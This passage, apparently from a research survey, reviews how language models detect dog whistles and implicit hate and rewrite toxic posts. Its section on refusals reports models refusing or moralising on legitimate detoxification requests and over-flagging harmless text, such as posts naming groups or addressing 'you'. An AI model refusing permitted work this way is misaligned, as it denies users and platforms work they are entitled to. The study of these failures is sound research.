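| 7 million from Twitter | 2.5 | Filters, then extracts words | 10.0 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| The same Twitter posts | 2.5 | Asks a model | 0.9 | 60.3 | 1.2 |

On Twitter, the cautious version found about two of the roughly 140 hidden terms. The version that prompted a model found most of them, but more than 99% of its suggestions were wrong. Sasse and colleagues used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and a larger one might be more selective. A rewriter that automatically added these models' suggestions to its list of codes would fill it with harmless words.

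Emoji, recent terms such as "jogger", and phrases with common innocent uses, such as "Federal Reserve", were especially hard to find. On Gab, EarShot mostly returned open slurs. The researchers think the hate-speech filter was partly responsible, since it passed on only posts it classified as hateful.

The scoring also has some weaknesses. Sasse and colleagues located the dog whistles on Gab and Twitter by matching text patterns, because they reasoned that such terms are distinctive and produce few false matches. This is hard to reconcile with Mendelsohn and colleagues' warning about innocent meanings. The program would be marked down for failing to recognise a term as code even if the term appeared only in its ordinary sense, and for identifying a real dog whistle that was missing from the glossary.

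### Metaphors and the models of 2026

A glossary helps even less with metaphors, because a writer can invent a new metaphor for each message. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Sheep's Skin, Wolf's Deeds* that GPT-4o and dedicated safety classifiers such as ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard often misclassify metaphorical hate as harmless.

Pleasant wording can similarly mislead a model. The detection system in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* misread a post alluding to the historical persecution of a minority as a harmless scene because of the words "enjoy" and "facilities". It also missed an insult to women in a Chinese post that used positive workplace words such as "promotion". In another post, it correctly connected "crime rate" with racist dog whistles.

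Newer models have improved, but they still miss many coded expressions. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 on 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Two trained annotators had marked every coded expression, including altered spellings, emoji and indirect descriptions. Much of this language isn't hateful, since people also use it to discuss sensitive subjects without triggering a platform's filters.

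Each model received four worked examples. In one condition, the prompt also included a guide to 11 ways of hiding a meaning, such as giving an existing phrase a new sense. The researchers repeated the test, with the same guide, on 800 Chinese reviews that another team had annotated. The table gives the models' precision, then recall, in locating the coded expressions.

| Model | English, no guide | English, with guide | Chinese, no guide | Chinese, with guide |
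|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% / 48% | 71% / 62% | 40% / 12% | 54% / 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% / 62% | 72% / 66% | 40% / 36% | 46% / 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 68% / 53% | 71% / 59% | 45% / 9% | 59% / 24% |

The English posts contained 1,737 coded expressions. With the guide, GPT-5.4 found roughly 240 more of them but also made about 230 more false flags. If a rewriter edited everything it flagged, many of the extra edits would be mistaken. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because DeepSeek V4 improved on both measures in English and all three models did in Chinese.

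Some of the English posts gave an existing phrase a new meaning, which is the kind of code closest to a dog whistle. GPT-5.4 recognised 56% of these posts as coded without the guide and 71% with it. Incomplete advice about hidden meanings can also reduce accuracy. Two of the four older guides tested made GPT-5.4 less accurate than it was with no guide. A prompt that warns a rewriter about a few kinds of code may therefore make it overlook others.

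*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded Chinese reviews and found a similar trade-off. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but had lower precision, while DeepSeek V3.2 had the best balance. The hidden message may be an ordinary complaint, as in the title, so a rewriter that recognised the code and assumed it was hateful could delete a customer's honest opinion of the food.

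### From recognition to rewriting

These datasets test only whether a model recognises dog whistles. A model could identify every one in Silent Signals and still write poor replacements, such as changing "cosmopolitan" to "certain" and leaving the hostility in place. But a model that doesn't recognise a dog whistle can remove it only by luck, so the detection results give some idea of how often a rewriter would fail because it missed one.

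They also suggest a better design than a list of words to delete. The program could still search for known terms, as El Attar and colleagues' program does for swear words, but would give the model each term's coded meaning and the surrounding conversation. The model would first classify the term as used in code, quoted or used in its ordinary sense, and edit only in the first case. If the classification was uncertain, the program could show the author the coded meaning and offer a substitute. A writer who meant "worldly" would lose little by changing the word.

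To measure whether this works, researchers would need several matched sentences containing each term, with a reference rewrite for every sentence that needs one. One set could use "jogger", which some people began using as a racist code word in 2020, after Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man, was shot while he was out running. The sentences below are invented.

| Sentence | Use of the word | Reference |
|---|---|---|
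| "Three joggers passed my house before breakfast." | Ordinary | Unchanged |
| "This street was quiet until the joggers moved in." | Coded | "This street is noisier than it used to be." |
| "He writes 'joggers' so that the filter won't catch his racism." | Quoted in criticism | Unchanged |

Researchers could use the coded sentences to measure how often a rewriter misses toxicity, and the others to measure how often it makes unnecessary edits. They could also give credit only when a rewriter handles all three sentences in a set correctly. A program that always copies its input would get two of the three right, and one that always deletes "joggers" would get none right, so neither would earn credit.

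Some of the material for a test already exists. Kruk and colleagues' 124 labelled sentences include coded and ordinary uses of the same 13 terms, and their 7 million unsorted passages must contain many more. The 16,550 published examples aren't enough on their own because GPT-4 marked all of them as coded, so a rewriter could do well on a test made from them by editing every sentence.

The judges would have to know the codes, but Kruk and colleagues' crowd workers identified the right term only about half the time. Members of a hateful in-group know the codes best but, as Mendelsohn and colleagues point out, have little reason to reveal them. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist language, describes a procedure in which experts see a word with examples of its use and decide whether it belongs to a group's code. The same experts could also judge what an in-group reader would still understand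 from a rewrite.

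## Refusals and false alarms: when harmless or legitimate text is caught

A model that recognises stereotypes and coded language can still rewrite poorly if it reacts to them too readily. It may refuse to rewrite a hateful post when someone wants the hate removed, or it may mistake a harmless post for an attack.

### Refusing to detoxify

In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave nine models roughly 47,000 toxic English texts from three datasets. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and seven open models, the newest from 2025. The whole instruction was "Detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning."

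The researchers count every refusal as a false refusal, because the request is legitimate however toxic the text is. They also count partial refusals, in which the model rewrites the text but adds moral advice. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, sorted the outputs, and its labels matched two human annotators' joint verdict on 87% of a sample of 200 outputs.

The nine models refused or moralised in 2.7% to 16.9% of cases on a collection of offensive tweets and in 3.7% to 20.1% on ParaDetox. Rates were highest on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, at 19.4% for GPT-3.5, 26.4% for Mistral and 32.5% for Mixtral. Yet Mixtral had the lowest rate of the nine on ParaDetox, so a model that rarely refuses or moralises on one kind of text can do so often on another.

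These figures don't separate refusals from moralising. The difference matters because a platform could cut a sentence of advice from the end of a rewrite, but it can't use an apology like those LLaMA-2 Chat gave in the DetoxLLM tests. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), an experiment in which models edited social media posts, used a narrower definition of refusal, which excluded any output that could itself be a post, even if it moralised.

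Some of the refusals may also be reasonable. ParaDetox contains only sentences that people managed to rewrite, but nobody screened HateXplain that way, so it probably includes many texts that can't be detoxified.

### Group names matter more than swear words

Only about 20% of the refused HateXplain texts contained swear words, compared with about 50% for the offensive tweets and 60% for ParaDetox. Im and colleagues suggest that group names triggered many of the refusals, since HateXplain contains far more of them. Posts that express veiled prejudice often name a group but contain no swear words. A model that refuses text because it names a group may therefore reject the same posts that a rewriter trained on profanity leaves unchanged.

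The evidence for this is incomplete. The paper doesn't report how many HateXplain texts contain swear words overall, so swearing may be more or less common in the refused texts than in the rest. It also isn't clear whether Phi-4 counted slurs as swear words. The refused texts had higher toxicity scores than the average for their dataset, which suggests that open hate led to more refusals than veiled hate, but the paper doesn't report a separate refusal rate for implicit toxicity.

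To see which groups the refusals affected most, they calculated a bias ratio for each category:

R = (category's share of the refused texts) / (category's share of all texts)

If 10% of all texts mention a nationality but 16.3% of refused texts do, the ratio R is 1.63, which is the average the researchers found for nationality. The average was 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideologies, and 0.81 for gender and sex. If each text belonged to only one category, R would also equal the category's refusal rate divided by the overall refusal rate. With an overall rate of 20%, models would then refuse about 33% of texts about nationality and 16% of those about gender. These figures are rough because many texts mention several categories.

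The ratio doesn't adjust for how abusive the texts are, and the posts about nationality may have been more abusive. But *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy) found that when users ask for harmful content, refusal rates also depend on the target's gender, sexual orientation, nationality and religion.

Im and colleagues propose translating the text into another language, detoxifying it there, and translating it back, which made refusals much rarer in their test. Developers could also change how models are trained. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that models trained on the reasons for refusing, without the refusal statements, make fewer false refusals and remain safe.

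### Harmless tweets labelled as hate

A model can also be too sensitive when it only has to judge a text. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) asked three models whether statements were hate speech. They excluded texts with profanity and used 1,200 from Latent Hatred, 1,200 from Social Bias Frames and 260 from ToxiGen. Half of the texts were hateful and half were harmless. They tried five prompts, including a yes/no question, a multiple-choice question and a request for an explanation.

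The paper reports each model's precision and recall. Because the two halves are equal in size, these also give the share of harmless texts flagged:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For LLaMA-2 Chat with the yes/no prompt on Latent Hatred, this is 0.80 × 0.36 / 0.64, or about 45%. The table gives the range over the five prompts.

| Model | Latent Hatred | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen |
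|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20–32% | 7–13% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2 Chat 7B | 33–63% | 18–41% | 5–18% |
| Mixtral | 51–99% | 21–100% | 0–22% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to harmless texts that mention a group alongside an unpleasant subject. Their example is the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home", which reports a crime and expresses no hatred. ToxiGen's harmless sentences, such as one about Muslims migrating in the 19th century, are easier to recognize as harmless.

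That explanation is plausible, but the numbers have other causes too. With the multiple-choice prompt, Mixtral called every Social Bias Frames text hateful, which looks more like a failure to handle the format than a reaction to particular groups. The tweets that crowd workers labeled harmless in Latent Hatred came from hate groups' accounts, so some may carry a hostile meaning that the workers missed.

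GPT-3.5 flagged at least a fifth of the harmless tweets in Latent Hatred. The paper concludes from the model's similar precision and recall that it wasn't over-sensitive, but the two were similar only because it also missed 24% to 37% of the hateful tweets.

### The same sentence with a different group

Newer models do better, at least on simple sentences. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four Chinese models in September 2026 on sentences from HateCheck, comparing versions of each sentence that differed only in which of seven groups it named. This controls for wording, which the comparison of datasets in *Don't Go To Extremes* couldn't do.

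GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. The choice of test sentences made the model look more biased, because 8 of the 13 false alarms about Black people were on slurs that members of the group had reclaimed, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. When groups were compared on identical sentences, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points, and the margin of error nearly included no gap at all. MiniMax M3.1 Flash flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge it. A rewriter with this weakness could tone down the criticism along with the quotation.

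Two of the models instead missed hateful sentences more often when they were about women than when the same sentences were about other groups, by 8.3 points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the version about trans people hate speech. Another possible explanation for the low refusal ratio for gender is that models don't recognise the hate in those texts.

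Older detectors still flag harmless text about gay people as hateful. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones. A typical false alarm across the detectors began "Gay people are awesome".

False alarms are harder to judge when the comment contains no offensive term. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, found that about half of GPT-4o's false alarms were of this kind. GPT-4o flagged comments without offensive terms at a lower rate than comments with them, but comments without them were far more common. In one case, a GPT model flagged "Can you read?", which raters had called harmless. The model's explanation was that the writer probably meant to mock someone's intelligence, and many readers would agree. So some apparent false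 alarms may be correct detections of implicit toxicity that the raters missed.

Giving a model more background information can make it flag harmless text. According to *Cracking the Code*, models given more than the name or an example of each coding device were more likely to label neutral statements about sensitive groups as implicit hate. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), adding background led a classifier to flag 187 harmless posts that it had previously passed and miss 158 hateful posts that it had previously caught. One of the harmless posts warned that becoming a "groyper", a follower of a far-right online movement, ruins people's lives. A rewriter that looks up the coded meaning of a dog whistle could make both kinds of error.

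Models often miss hateful text as well as flagging harmless text. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), ordinary prompting methods caught only 42% to 59% of the hateful statements. A prompt that makes a model less sensitive could therefore cause it to miss even more.

### Comments that say "you"

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, identified second-person words such as "you" and "your" as a cause of false alarms unrelated to protected groups. They compared models' labels with crowd workers' votes on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, flagged 12% of the harmless comments with no such words and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%.

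To check that the word "you" was responsible, the researchers changed it to "they" in comments that fewer than a fifth of raters had called toxic. Among replies deep in a thread, Haiku flagged 28.4% before the change and 19.5% after, and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 33.6% before and 21.9% after. Changing "they" to "you" in other comments raised Haiku's rate from 9.8% to 14.6%. For example, Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic but did not flag the version with "they".

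All seven language models tested rated comments as more toxic when they addressed someone, and better prompts didn't remove this bias. Because deeper replies address people more often, the bias made threads falsely appear to grow more toxic as they went on. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself strengthened this false trend, as did letting it reason for longer.

Here too, some of the flagged comments are insults. No rater had called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, though it is plainly an insult. Yue and Vance reply that the bias also appears on forums where annotators looked specifically for personal attacks or abuse. Their edits also point to a bias, because Haiku stopped flagging the lead paint comment when "you" was changed to "they", although the insult was the same. This bias could also mislead anyone who uses such a model to grade rewrites,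 since a rewriter could lower the score by changing a pronoun.

### From a false alarm to a spurious edit

All of these studies of false alarms measured labeling rather than rewriting. Im and colleagues measured rewriting, but only on toxic texts, so how often a prompted model unnecessarily edits harmless text can only be inferred from this evidence.

A false alarm becomes a spurious edit when a platform sends the flagged comment to a rewriter and the rewriter changes it. Yue and Vance's figures give an idea of the possible scale. In a sample where raters called 7.5% of comments toxic, Haiku flagged 65.0% of the toxic comments and 18.8% of the others. Out of 1,000 comments, that makes

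- 75 × 0.650 ≈ 49 toxic comments flagged
- 925 × 0.188 ≈ 174 harmless comments flagged.

If the rewriter changed all 223 comments, 174 of its edits (about 78%) would be to comments the raters considered harmless. The real share should be lower, because a rewriter can return a comment unchanged and some of the 174 are probably rude enough to benefit from editing.

Besides wasting effort, the edits could remove information or change the tone. A model avoiding the sensitive subject in the headline about vandals might write "Vandals target Maryland home", which hides who the victims were. A model could also make a blunt but fair reply to another reader too polite.

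ParaDeHate contains at least one edit of a harmless tweet. In the example, which Yuan and colleagues print, someone says they hate "people who agree with everything I say" and jokingly asks for a fight. GPT-4o-mini turned this into an earnest wish that people "would share their own opinions or challenge my thoughts". The tweet contained no hate, so the edit only removed the joke. The edited tweet then became training data for a smaller rewriting model.

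### Deciding first whether a comment can be detoxified

Ke, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *To Paraphrase or Not*, propose that a system should decide whether a toxic comment is worth rewriting before it tries. Their method, detoxifiability-aware detoxification (DID), prompts a model to remove a comment that meets any of three criteria:

- its intent is so malicious that no faithful version could be harmless
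- it would lose its main point along with the toxicity
- it has no real content, as with spam or gibberish.

For any other comment, the model identifies the harmful meaning and rewrites the comment. If a toxicity classifier rejects the result, the system checks again whether the comment is detoxifiable and may retry, using a record of what failed. This can stop a bad rewrite before anyone sees it, whereas DetoxLLM's warning comes after the rewrite. But DID assumes the comment is toxic, so it wouldn't protect harmless comments from false alarms.

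The researchers tested DID on 1,000 toxic comments from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform, and 1,000 English ones from Jigsaw. They report a rewriting rate, P, which is the share of detoxifiable comments that the system rewrote successfully, and an overall success rate, D, which also counts comments that it correctly chose to remove.

For a system that removes nothing, the two rates are identical, so the paper appears to count a comment as detoxifiable whenever the system tries to rewrite it. If every removal counts as correct, the share removed is

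r = (D − P) / (1 − P)

The last two columns of the table use this formula. All three methods used DeepSeek-R1, and the step-by-step prompt also included an instruction to judge first whether the text could be detoxified.

| Comments | Method | P | D | Removed, per 1,000 | Rewritten successfully, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu | Direct prompt | 45.9% | 45.9% | 0 | 459 |
| | Step-by-step prompt | 54.3% | 63.6% | 204 | 432 |
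| | DID | 73.0% | 92.3% | 715 | 208 |
| Jigsaw | Direct prompt | 57.6% | 57.6% | 0 | 576 |
| | Step-by-step prompt | 78.2% | 80.5% | 105 | 700 |
| | DID | 77.6% | 87.1% | 424 | 447 |

On this reading, DID did best overall because it removed so much. It successfully rewrote fewer than half as many Xiaohongshu comments as the direct prompt did. This fits poorly with Ke and colleagues' own argument that deleting every toxic comment leaves comment sections sparse and drives users away.

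Many of the removals may still have been right. The model's decisions agreed well with human judgements on a sample of Xiaohongshu comments (a kappa of 0.80), though the paper doesn't give the sample's size. The direct prompt's successes may also include rewrites that passed the classifier only by changing the subject. But the same formula suggests that DID removed about 44% of the comments in a further test on ParaDetox. People had written an acceptable version of every sentence there, so DID seems to have removed comments too readily, at least in this test.

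The paper's worked example shows how hard the decision is. A commenter says that girls are obsessed with Ivy League degrees and that marriage doesn't need a Harvard diploma. The classifier rejects the first rewrite, in which women "tend to overvalue" such credentials. In the second, "some individuals highly regard" them. This removes the generalisation about women and keeps the opinion about marriage, which works well if marriage was the point. If the commenter mainly wanted to complain about women, the new version hides that.

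### Should anyone rewrite hateful text?

Phan and colleagues call rewriting a promising alternative to deletion or banning. The main argument for rewriting is that it can keep a legitimate complaint in the discussion. Someone who blames immigrants for a housing shortage, for example, may have a real grievance about rent. Deleting too readily also harms the people moderation should protect. Zhang and colleagues warn that a platform that filtered out every discussion of Black people would also be unfair.

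The main argument against rewriting is that a polite version can disguise what the speaker meant. An opinion piece in VentureBeat, *To truly target hate speech, moderation must extend beyond civility* (2022), argues that attention to politeness distracts from the substance of white supremacist speech and helps normalise it. *Can large language models effectively reshape online implicit hate speech?* found that models often replace one harm with a more covert one, which supports this concern. Disguise can also protect the speaker. In one ParaDeHate pair, GPT-4o-mini changed a homophobic slur to "you're not being open", so readers would no longer know the writer had used a slur.

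*Alternative Speech* (2024) partly meets this objection. Under its guidelines, annotators should keep the speaker's intent and tone where they can, but always remove the harm, even if the intent is lost. This prevents a rewrite from hiding the hate in politer words. However, it can produce a statement that the speaker never made and doesn't believe, which is acceptable as an example of better speech but misleading if presented under the speaker's name.

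Much therefore depends on who sees the rewrite and who approves it. L3S, a German research institute, asks whether a platform may rephrase a post without its author's consent. Suggesting a rewrite before the author posts leaves the wording up to the author, but it could also teach people determined to post hate how to get past moderators. A platform could also show readers a softened version with the original one click away, as one group saw in Park and colleagues' HateBuffer study. This hides less, but readers who click are still exposed to the original.

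The case for rewriting is strongest when a post contains a complaint or argument that still makes sense without the attack on a group. The post complaining about rent has one, but the Latent Hatred example about majority-white places does not. Deleting a post like that, or leaving it up for others to answer, is more honest than rewriting it politely.
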